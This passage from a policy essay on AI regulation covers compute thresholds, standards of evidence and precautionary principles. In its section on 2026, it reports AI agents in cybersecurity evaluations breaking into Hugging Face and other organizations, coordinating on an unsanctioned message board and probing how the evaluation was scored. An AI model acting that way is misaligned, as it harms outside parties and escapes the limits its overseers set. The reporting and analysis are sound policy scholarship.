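| 2.1 months (Ho's high end) | 50-fold | 4.2 × 10^20 | Under both |

The lower rows are somewhat doubtful. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 6.8 × 10^22 operations cost about $48,000, which seems very little for an ability that would have cost $70 million three years earlier. Ho also doubts his own figure of a tenfold gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies the later model's methods were about a million times more efficient, which he finds hard to believe from looking at the algorithms. There is little data, because companies rarely publish how much computing they used for training, and tests stop being useful too quickly to track progress over many years. One critic argued that an estimate Ho had worked on might be as much as nine times too fast.

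Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data. Some may also come from a few changes in method that help large models much more than small ones. If so, the headline rate overstates how quickly dangerous abilities become available to people with little computing power, whom a compute threshold misses.

The conclusion still holds without the extreme estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training computation as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that the improvement is between twofold and fivefold a year. Even at twofold a year, the computation needed to reach the ability that American officials had in mind in 2023 has fallen most of the way to the EU's threshold.

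Thresholds also give companies a slight push to use less computation, as Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). American law regulates banks by the amount of capital they hold, and banks generally want to grow, so few of them will shrink to escape the rules. Computation, however, is a cost that AI developers already want to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

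### Copying a larger model, and thinking for longer

Distillation is the quickest way to get more ability out of less training. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model picks up abilities that came from someone else's training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 with a 235-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. The small model scored 86 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems and the large one scored 85.7 percent, although the large one had supposedly taken nearly 60,000 times as much training computation.

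That ratio is misleading for legal purposes. The large model has only about thirty times as many parameters, so a ratio of 60,000 presumably leaves out the computation used to train the small model before distillation. California's count includes the small model's original training run, which would make the ratio much lower, but it doesn't include the training of the large model that served as teacher.

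How much distillation weakens a computing-power threshold depends on what the threshold is for. A distilled model can approach its teacher but, as Ho notes, distillation does not by itself let a developer surpass the largest models. If the teacher was over the line, a regulator has already had the chance to learn what abilities of that kind look like. Distillation therefore does little to weaken a threshold as an early warning, but it does make the threshold worse at tracking everyone who has a dangerous model, because the copies take little computing power to make and few of them will be over the line.

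Developers can also spend more computation after training, during inference, when the model is answering. A user can put the same question to a model many times and keep the best answer, and reasoning models work through long chains of intermediate steps. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computation could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. All the thresholds compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) depend on training computation, and none of the regimes imposes a duty tied to inference.

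Extra inference has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* itself doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. Arnold and Bernardo point out that, with the same amount of inference, a model with more training still tends to do better. The number of training operations can therefore still rank models roughly by capability, even as the ability that corresponds to any particular number rises. This ranking can help a regulator find the most capable models, but it doesn't establish whether every model below 10^26 operations is safe.

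### More models above the line

As budgets grow, more models cross a fixed line, even though better methods let capable models stay under it. Heim and Koessler counted only a handful of models above 10^25 in July 2024, and Epoch AI counted 33 a year later. Epoch AI gave figures above 10^26 for two models, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26).

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 for the later date. For 2030, the central projection is 235, with a range of 61 to 528. These figures count each large training run once and include only notable models, so a law that counted every variant separately would cover more models. However, one company may train several of these models, and the revenue condition in SB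 53 limits its heavier duties to larger companies.

Ball thought this left regulators with two bad options. If they kept raising the line to match the largest models, it would apply only to a few big companies, which he thought already took safety seriously, and smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities unregulated. They could instead leave the line fixed, but they would then end up supervising much of the industry. He preferred to stop using compute thresholds to regulate models, though he was willing to keep reporting requirements at the frontier. He disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than his title suggests, since they also want the threshold mainly for notification and testing.

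The dilemma arises because people want the line to serve two purposes. The first is to identify models that go beyond all earlier ones. If the largest training runs had kept growing fourfold a year after GPT-4, they would now take about 4 × 10^27 operations, so a line for this purpose should be well above 10^26. Maldonado's argument that the legal definition should move with the frontier fits this purpose. The second is to cover every model with some fixed, dangerous level of ability, which means the line should fall over time. It should now be near 2 × 10^25 on the slowest assumption in the table, and near 7 × 10^22 on Ho's best guess. No single number can serve both purposes, and the gap between the two thresholds grows every year.

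Heim and Koessler give reasons not to lower the line as fast as efficiency improves. Models of a certain ability may turn out to be safer than people feared. Society may also get better at coping with them, for example if AI helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. And lowering the line subjects startups and universities to rules they would find expensive to follow. The line might therefore need to fall as fast as efficiency improves, but no faster, and it could be right to lower it more slowly or even raise it.

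### Ways to correct the line

Some repairs apply to one model at a time. The EU corrects over-inclusion by letting developers rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is covered. Rebutting it should get easier as the frontier advances, even if the threshold stays the same, because the model is compared with the most advanced ones. The European Commission can correct under-inclusion by designating smaller models, using criteria that include a model's training data and how many businesses use it. The weakness of this power is that the Commission has to find these models itself, whereas developers above the threshold must report themselves within two weeks.

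Changing the compute threshold corrects errors that affect many models at once. The EU's act requires the Commission to consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware when it changes the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips do not make a model trained with 10^25 operations any more dangerous, although they let more developers afford one. Heim and Koessler also regret that the act's guidance leaves out two better reasons for changing the threshold: new knowledge about which models are risky and changes in how well society can cope.

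Whether California's yearly review is frequent enough depends on how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls, which is disputed. If it halves every 16 months, the line is off by a factor of 1.7 after a year, which hardly matters for a threshold accurate only to a power of ten. If it falls tenfold a year, the line is off by a factor of ten by the next review, which is the difference between the American and European lines.

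Officials with the power to update a threshold may stretch a law about catastrophes to cover ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause to prevent this. It could, for instance, allow an update to add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. A clause can also require the regulator to remove models that it confidently believes pose little risk. This limits the mistakes officials can make when they change the threshold, though it doesn't correct the original number. The original FRONTIER bill more crudely allowed only increases, which could fix a threshold that covered too many models but not one that covered too few.

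The line could also move automatically. Hooker proposes setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, and judging models by an index of several measures instead of computation alone. Heim and Koessler mention a line at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Either rule would keep the number of covered models manageable without a vote or review. But a moving line would also exempt a model once enough larger ones exist, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed, which is a serious defect in a law meant to keep models from helping people make weapons.

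*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, without reference to computation. This would cover a model like GPT-5 however few operations its training took. But a developer can't be sure before training whether the definition will apply, and somebody has to decide how to measure performance.

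Many people on both sides of this dispute, including Heim and Koessler, Arnold and Bernardo, and van der Geest, recommend combining computation with tests of ability. If computation is used only to choose which models to test, the developer of a harmless model above the line spends some time and money on testing but does not have to keep safeguards the model doesn't need. A dangerous model below the line could still be missed, because nobody is obliged to test it. The natural remedy is to set the computation line fairly low, require little of the developers who cross it, and use test results to decide whether to impose anything burdensome. This keeps the burden of a low line small only if legislators resist adding to the duties that apply there.

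None of these repairs would help if dangerous models took so little computing power to train that nobody would notice. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that continued progress could make it possible to train them on small, unmonitored computing clusters, and eventually perhaps on a single consumer graphics processor. A government could still lower the legal threshold, but it would have no practical way to find out who had crossed it.

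## Evidence of danger before harm

Even a count of training operations that tracked ability perfectly would not show whether the ability was dangerous. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly on this ground, telling Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science." Martin Casado, a partner at Ben Horowitz's firm, wrote that lawmakers should keep to the existing rules until they understood the marginal risks of AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements to argue against the standard of evidence behind them.

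In steps, the objection is:

1. A government needs evidence of a danger before it burdens people to prevent it.
2. The evidence must be harm that has already happened, or at least a demonstrated marginal risk.
3. When officials drew the first lines, in 2023 and 2024, they had neither.
4. So the lines were arbitrary.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, though how much evidence is needed presumably depends on how heavy the burden is. The third step is almost trivially true of the American line, since no model above 10^26 operations existed until Grok 3. It also fairly describes the European line, which covered GPT-4, a model the public had used for a year without a catastrophe. The dispute is therefore mostly about what kinds of evidence should count.

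### The case for a demanding standard

The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularized the view, in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, but it doesn't require observed harm, because a compelling case could in principle rest on laboratory results or theory.

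In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and more research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements showed which it was. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously pursues something its makers did not intend, is speculative in the same way. They expect organizations to catch such systems early, because a system has to do well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down.

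Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Experts disagree deeply about AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust forecasters' estimates of its probability. They conclude that a licensing law would impose one side's worldview on the other.

Astronomers could rule out an impact from the asteroid because they already had telescopes and a system for sharing observations, and they looked harder once the estimated risk passed 1 percent. The speculative risk justified collecting evidence long before it would have justified evacuating anyone.

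Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their later essay for the Knight Institute (May 2026), says explicitly that precaution is sometimes warranted. It describes three features that make an intervention extraordinary: restricting people because of anticipated harm, burdening companies for what other people might do with their products, and bypassing normal democratic processes. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

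The lines differ a good deal by these criteria. SB 53 went through the ordinary legislative process and mainly requires disclosure. Biden's order used executive authority under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, but it required only information. The MONITOR Act would keep a product off the market because of what might happen after release, so it needs much more evidence than the other two, even though Congress would have to pass it.

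Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, rather than restrict models. They propose helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biological materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. But they cost money before any harm occurs, so a strict demand for observed harm would count against them too. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by demanding strong justification only for restrictions on freedom. They also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to be useful however AI develops. Their position is a serious objection to licensing but gives little support to critics of a reporting threshold.

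The argument also does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, as a review in Jotwell points out.

### Marginal risk as the test

The demand for a demonstrated marginal risk is more reasonable than the demand for harm, because researchers can sometimes measure what a model adds before anyone misuses it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for doing so. They were writing about open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the method applies more widely:

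1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how serious the risk already is without the model.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed how much risk open models add for two threats and reached opposite conclusions. In February 2024, the researchers judged that open models added little for attackers searching for software flaws. Automated tools for finding flaws had existed for years, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could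 now adjust an open model to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the adjusted model without skill.

Marginal risk analysis becomes less useful if lawmakers may not act until it has produced a positive result. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six, though they added that an incomplete analysis might still be correct. In 2024, most of the research had neither demonstrated marginal risk nor ruled it out.

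A finding can also become outdated. The reassuring result about software flaws assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. That may have been a sensible assumption about the models of early 2024, but a threshold set above every existing model is meant for models that might upset the balance. A critic who cites the finding against such a threshold is therefore assuming the point in dispute. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not cover risks nobody has thought of yet.

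The answer also depends on the baseline. If an analyst compares each model with its immediate predecessor, every addition may look too small to regulate, as in the heap puzzle. SB 53 avoids this problem because its test for whether information was available elsewhere excludes other frontier models.

### A scale of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can indicate that an AI capability is dangerous before it causes harm. The table orders them by how directly they bear on actual harm.

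| Evidence | Example from AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A system that can write complex software should be able to find flaws in it | Whether practical obstacles get in the way |
| Trend | Successive models do better on technical tests | Whether the trend will continue, and at what point it becomes dangerous |
| Laboratory test | A model outscores most expert virologists on a virology test | Whether the ability would help in a real attack |
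| Incident without serious damage | Agents under test break into a real company's computers | Whether the conditions were unusual, and how much worse it could have been |
| Harm | Criminals defraud people using cloned voices | How much AI added, and whether worse is coming |

A well-tested theory can justify more confidence than an ambiguous incident, even though the incident is more direct evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The example shows that theory can be enough, but AI has no comparable theory. Physicists can calculate the energy released by a chain reaction, while scaling laws predict a model's loss and don't directly predict casualties.

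The report relies more on three historical cases. The energy industry case is the closest to a rule made before harm. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later made mostly accurate projections of global warming, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Officials who waited for observed damage would have ignored good evidence from models, although much of that evidence was in the companies' own files.

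Researchers were warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program intended to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the network's weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as businesses built on the network.

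The tobacco case is less relevant to rules made before harm occurs, because researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking was killing people. Tobacco companies paid for research and publicity to make the matter look unsettled, and the first American warning labels appeared only in 1966. The case supports mandatory disclosure. It is also a warning that people with a motive to delay can dispute almost any evidence, including evidence of observed harm.

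The early warnings were right in all three cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of governments overreacting. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Federal officials also restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later undid the export restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Cases chosen by either side don't show how often early warnings are right, but together they suggest that a government should be more willing to demand information than to impose bans.

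### How a high standard can block evidence

Casper and colleagues think the demand for evidence can be self-defeating, because companies hold much of the evidence about AI and have reasons not to disclose it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile and threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since a plaintiff might later use the documents in court. A legislature that waits for evidence in these conditions may wait a long time, and then mistake the lack of disclosed evidence for a sign that AI is safe.

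A good record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the tenth killed its crew, and that the earlier successes had made engineers less attentive to warnings.

The same problem arises in counting the years since 2023 without a catastrophe. Suppose catastrophes occurred at random at an average rate of one a year. The chance of three years without one would be only about 5 percent, so the record is fairly good evidence against a rate that high. If the rate were one every ten years, the chance would be about 74 percent, so the record is very weak evidence against that rate. Models have also become much more capable since 2023, which makes the early years even weaker evidence about the present danger.

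Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like rules on nutrition labels. Poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, since the rule would help produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, incident reporting and outside risk assessments. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of them as of February 2025, a government institute for studying AI.

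They defend compute thresholds the same way, at least until government agencies can evaluate models well. If a registration rule covers a company it shouldn't, that company does some unnecessary paperwork.

The argument works well for registration. It is weaker for outside risk assessments, which are expensive and could delay a release. Casper and colleagues reply that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, but that doesn't help a smaller developer that has promised nothing. Ignorance alone can't justify a reporting duty, or governments could demand reports about anything, so they need a reason to look in a particular place. In 2023 the reason was that models had tended to become more capable as they grew, and there was no data beyond 10^26 operations.

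Casper and colleagues mainly criticized a 2024 statement by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wrote that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" if lawmakers choose "highly committal policy." Casper's group complained that five of the 17 had industry ties that the statement did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but they do not make the standard wrong. As worded, the standard does not apply to a reporting rule, which commits a government to very little, so the two groups could easily have supported the same reporting law.

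The California report, for which Bommasani was a lead writer, ended up close to Casper's position. Its broad definition of evidence includes simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. It recommends public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events, all of which would generate more evidence. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and says that lawmakers should be able to change both what a threshold measures and the number it is set at.

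The report also describes how quickly the laboratory evidence was changing. Kapoor and colleagues had cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. By June 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. These results make it hard to say that there was still no evidence, although they do not measure the same thing as the earlier studies. The companies published them before any state required it, which counts a little against the claim that companies have to be forced to disclose evidence, but they still chose what to publish.

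### The record of 2026

The most important new evidence in the first half of 2026 was about cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, that the company's Claude Mythos Preview had revealed very real risks to the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. This is a laboratory result on the scale, because it concerns what a model can do, and defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws.

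Narayanan and Kapoor had replied to this kind of argument a month earlier. They wrote that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years and that defenders have benefited most, although attackers had the advantage for a time in the early years of the internet. They conceded that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again and put hospitals, schools and small government agencies at serious risk. Their concession bears on the reassuring finding of 2024, which assumed, among other things, that this balance was stable.

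AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, later attacked real targets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had earlier said, according to The Decoder, that the agents were trying to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

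The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic added a fourth case on September 9. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others. Four incidents is a tiny number among so many transcripts, but it is safer to treat four as a minimum because the first search missed one.

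Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. They also lacked the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and agreed to let METR investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a configuration mistake cannot explain that case.

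These events belong in the fourth row of the table because agents got into real systems without permission and nobody has reported serious damage. The events partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect bad behavior to appear early and then be corrected. But their argument is reassuring only if early trials are safe, and in these cases the agents attacked outsiders during the trials.

People have also misused AI deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Some of these cases were crimes with actual or intended victims, so they are closer to the last row than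 the accidents are.

### Whether the incidents support the lines

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how much computation they used to train the models involved. The models were probably above the European line, which dozens of others had passed by mid-2025, and may well have been above the American line of 10^26 too. But GPT-5 seems to have been below the American line, so even one of a leading company's best models may not reach it.

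Even if all of these models used more than 10^26 operations, that would do little to justify drawing the line there. Researchers would also need to know that models below the line behave differently in the same conditions, and nobody has published such a comparison. If most of the models that companies test on hacking tasks are above the line, most of the incidents will be too, whether or not models' behavior changes at that point.

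The details of the Hugging Face case count somewhat against thresholds based on training computation. InfoQ reported that the agents pursued goals together that they could not have achieved individually. Running hundreds of agents at once takes a great deal of computation, but no current threshold includes computation used after training. The Anthropic cases depended on how the test environment was configured and on safeguards that were switched off for testing. The same models with the same training might have done nothing harmful in a properly sealed environment.

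The incidents better support the worry that led officials to draw lines. Biden's order named automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as dangers in 2023, when the evidence was mostly theory and trends. Within three years, agents had broken into real companies and ignored the limits of their tests. The drafters didn't have this evidence, and their guess could have been right by luck. But the incidents make it harder to dismiss theory and trends as no evidence at all.

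They also show a gap in the laws meant to gather evidence. SB 53's reporting rule is meant to provide warning, but it covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not be reportable on that ground. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* concludes that state laws may be ill-equipped for such events and that the European duty to report them also has important limitations. It mentions two other incidents that became known only later, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about that breach until September, according to Information Age (November 2026). The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor.

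No AI model is known to have contributed to deaths, injuries or damage on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. There is also no known case of a biological attack carried out with a model's help, or of a developer being unable to shut down its own agents. The evidence on biological weapons consists of laboratory tests and some disrupted attempts at misuse, so a law that treats biological and cyber risks as equally well established goes beyond what researchers know.

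### Rules written too early, and laws that already exist

Amodei accepts part of the critics' case. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might become very dangerous, but not exactly how, or how best to test for it. Detailed laws written then could easily have imposed pointless duties while missing the biggest risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. If a developer fixes a list of requirements for future models, he says, items that hardly matter are likely to take up 95 percent of the effort, and the list will omit some of the largest risks. A statute is also much harder to change than a company's policy.

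Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws in 2025. By June 2026, Amodei thought that the risks were "clearly here" and that disclosure was no longer enough. He now wants outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers, and the government to be able to block models that fail. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

He worries about premature rules mainly because of what they might require. A legislature can know enough to decide which companies to question without knowing which safeguards they should install. This is why he could oppose detailed requirements in 2024 and still propose a compute threshold in 2026. He also fears that waiting for clearer evidence has already put the response at least a year behind the technology.

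Some critics think new rules are unnecessary even now, because existing law already covers the harm. Advocates for Self-Government's *Freedom First* notes that fraud statutes apply to deception by AI, and that consumer protection and civil rights laws apply whether a person or a machine did the damage. This view gained some support on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without a law specific to rogue agents, the Los Angeles Times reported.

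Bommasani and colleagues agree that courts fill the gap when there is no specific legislation, but they describe litigation as reactive and piecemeal. The Morris case ended in a conviction, which did nothing to secure the internet. Lawsuits against tobacco companies exposed their internal research and led to a settlement worth more than $200 billion over 25 years, but the settlement came in 1998, more than three decades after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Lawsuits also do little about incidents that a company has not disclosed.

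Liability also requires judging danger in advance. California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards. To prove that, the state will have to point to what OpenAI could have known before July 2026, such as test results, trends in its models' abilities and earlier incidents. A critic who wants the courts to handle AI is relying on judges to accept the same kinds of evidence that a legislature could not use under the four-step objection.

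## Weighing early rules against late ones

Judges and legislators may have to weigh the same evidence about AI, but at different times. A court asks after an attack whether the company should have foreseen it. A legislature can act beforehand and accept that some of its rules will prove unnecessary, or wait and accept that some harm will come first. People who favor acting early argue that a government can repeal a bad rule but can't undo a catastrophe. This is a strong argument, although rules can be hard to repeal, and it doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe has to be to justify a rule or where to draw the line.

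### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only precaution

Defenders of early rules often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of views holding that uncertainty about a serious harm is not a sufficient reason to delay preventing it. The versions differ so much that a person can accept one and reject another.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction without obliging anyone to act. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls the weak versions a truism, though a useful one against people who demand proof before spending anything. Applied to AI,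 the weak version counts against waiting for observed harm, but it doesn't help regulators choose between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that the proponent of a risky activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden. Sunstein takes the strong principle to demand controls on any activity that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the controls. The MONITOR Act is somewhat similar, since it requires government approval before release. But as Sunstein remarks of Wingspread, everything depends on what the proponent has to show. A developer can show that a model passes a set of tests, but it can't prove that the model will never contribute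 to a disaster.

Sunstein later proposed versions limited to the worst harms. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) presents one that applies when a catastrophe is possible. He treats such cases separately for the practical reasons that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. He also relies on the difference between risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The American frontier laws are closest to this version, because their definitions of catastrophic risk leave out smaller harms.

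Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. American AI rules have followed roughly this order, from the reports of 2023 to the approval schemes that members of Congress proposed in 2026, but that doesn't show that the evidence has grown as fast as the demands.

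### Whether the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulating also creates risks. Requiring long trials for new medicines protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In 2001 American officials were deciding whether to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and send people to private wells with even more arsenic in them. If a possible risk is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids both the old standard and the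 new one, because each carries such a risk.

The same difficulty comes up with AI. A new model might help someone make a weapon, so the strong principle forbids releasing it. The model might also help researchers find a cure, or help a hospital fix its software before criminals break in, so the principle also forbids withholding it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice losses more than missed gains and look at one risk at a time.

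Defenders of precaution have replied in several ways, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reviews. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is too timid. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, depending on how things turn out. Maximin picks the first, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

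- nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is very insecure
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic ones

The second condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. People care a great deal about what more capable models might bring, such as new drugs, so Gardiner's principle doesn't easily support a ban on training them. It supports a testing requirement more readily, because testing delays a model by weeks or months and most of the gains still arrive. The fourth condition reopens the argument about what counts as evidence.

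Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps the principle adjustable. A user has to specify how serious the harm must be, how much must be known about it, and what precaution follows. The combination must be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle doesn't also forbid the precaution, and efficient, meaning that people choose the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. A rule against anything that might conceivably kill many people fails the consistency test, because a ban on AI models might also conceivably kill many people. A rule that requires credible scientific evidence of the threat can pass if there is such evidence that models help with weapons and only speculation that a short delay would kill people.

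Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, says Sunstein attacked a straw man, because most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a little unfair, because some people did hold the view Sunstein criticized. He quotes the president of Friends of the Earth telling a Senate committee in 2002 that the principle means preventing an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur." Gardiner and Steel avoid the objection by giving up that view. Under their versions, regulators would in practice compare the harms of acting and not acting, which is much of what Sunstein wanted.

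In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs defends the strong version of the principle as a rule about who must do the research. A firm that bears the burden of proof has to study its product before anyone is hurt. Sachs denies that this means eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs. The rule suits AI fairly well because developers know much more about their models than officials do.

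### Too early to know, too late to control

In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge called this timing problem the dilemma of control. People cannot predict a technology's social effects early in its life, and by the time they discover the bad ones, so much of the economy depends on it that control is very difficult. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his short version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the later difficulty is largely political, because people and companies have come to depend on the technology and want it to continue.

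The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2023) applied the dilemma to AI and concluded that the real question about an emerging technology is when to regulate it. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise it quickly, outsiders cannot see how it works, and it spreads across many sectors at once. But fast revision could also help regulators, because a company that replaces its main model every few months can build a new requirement into the next one far more easily than a city can move a road.

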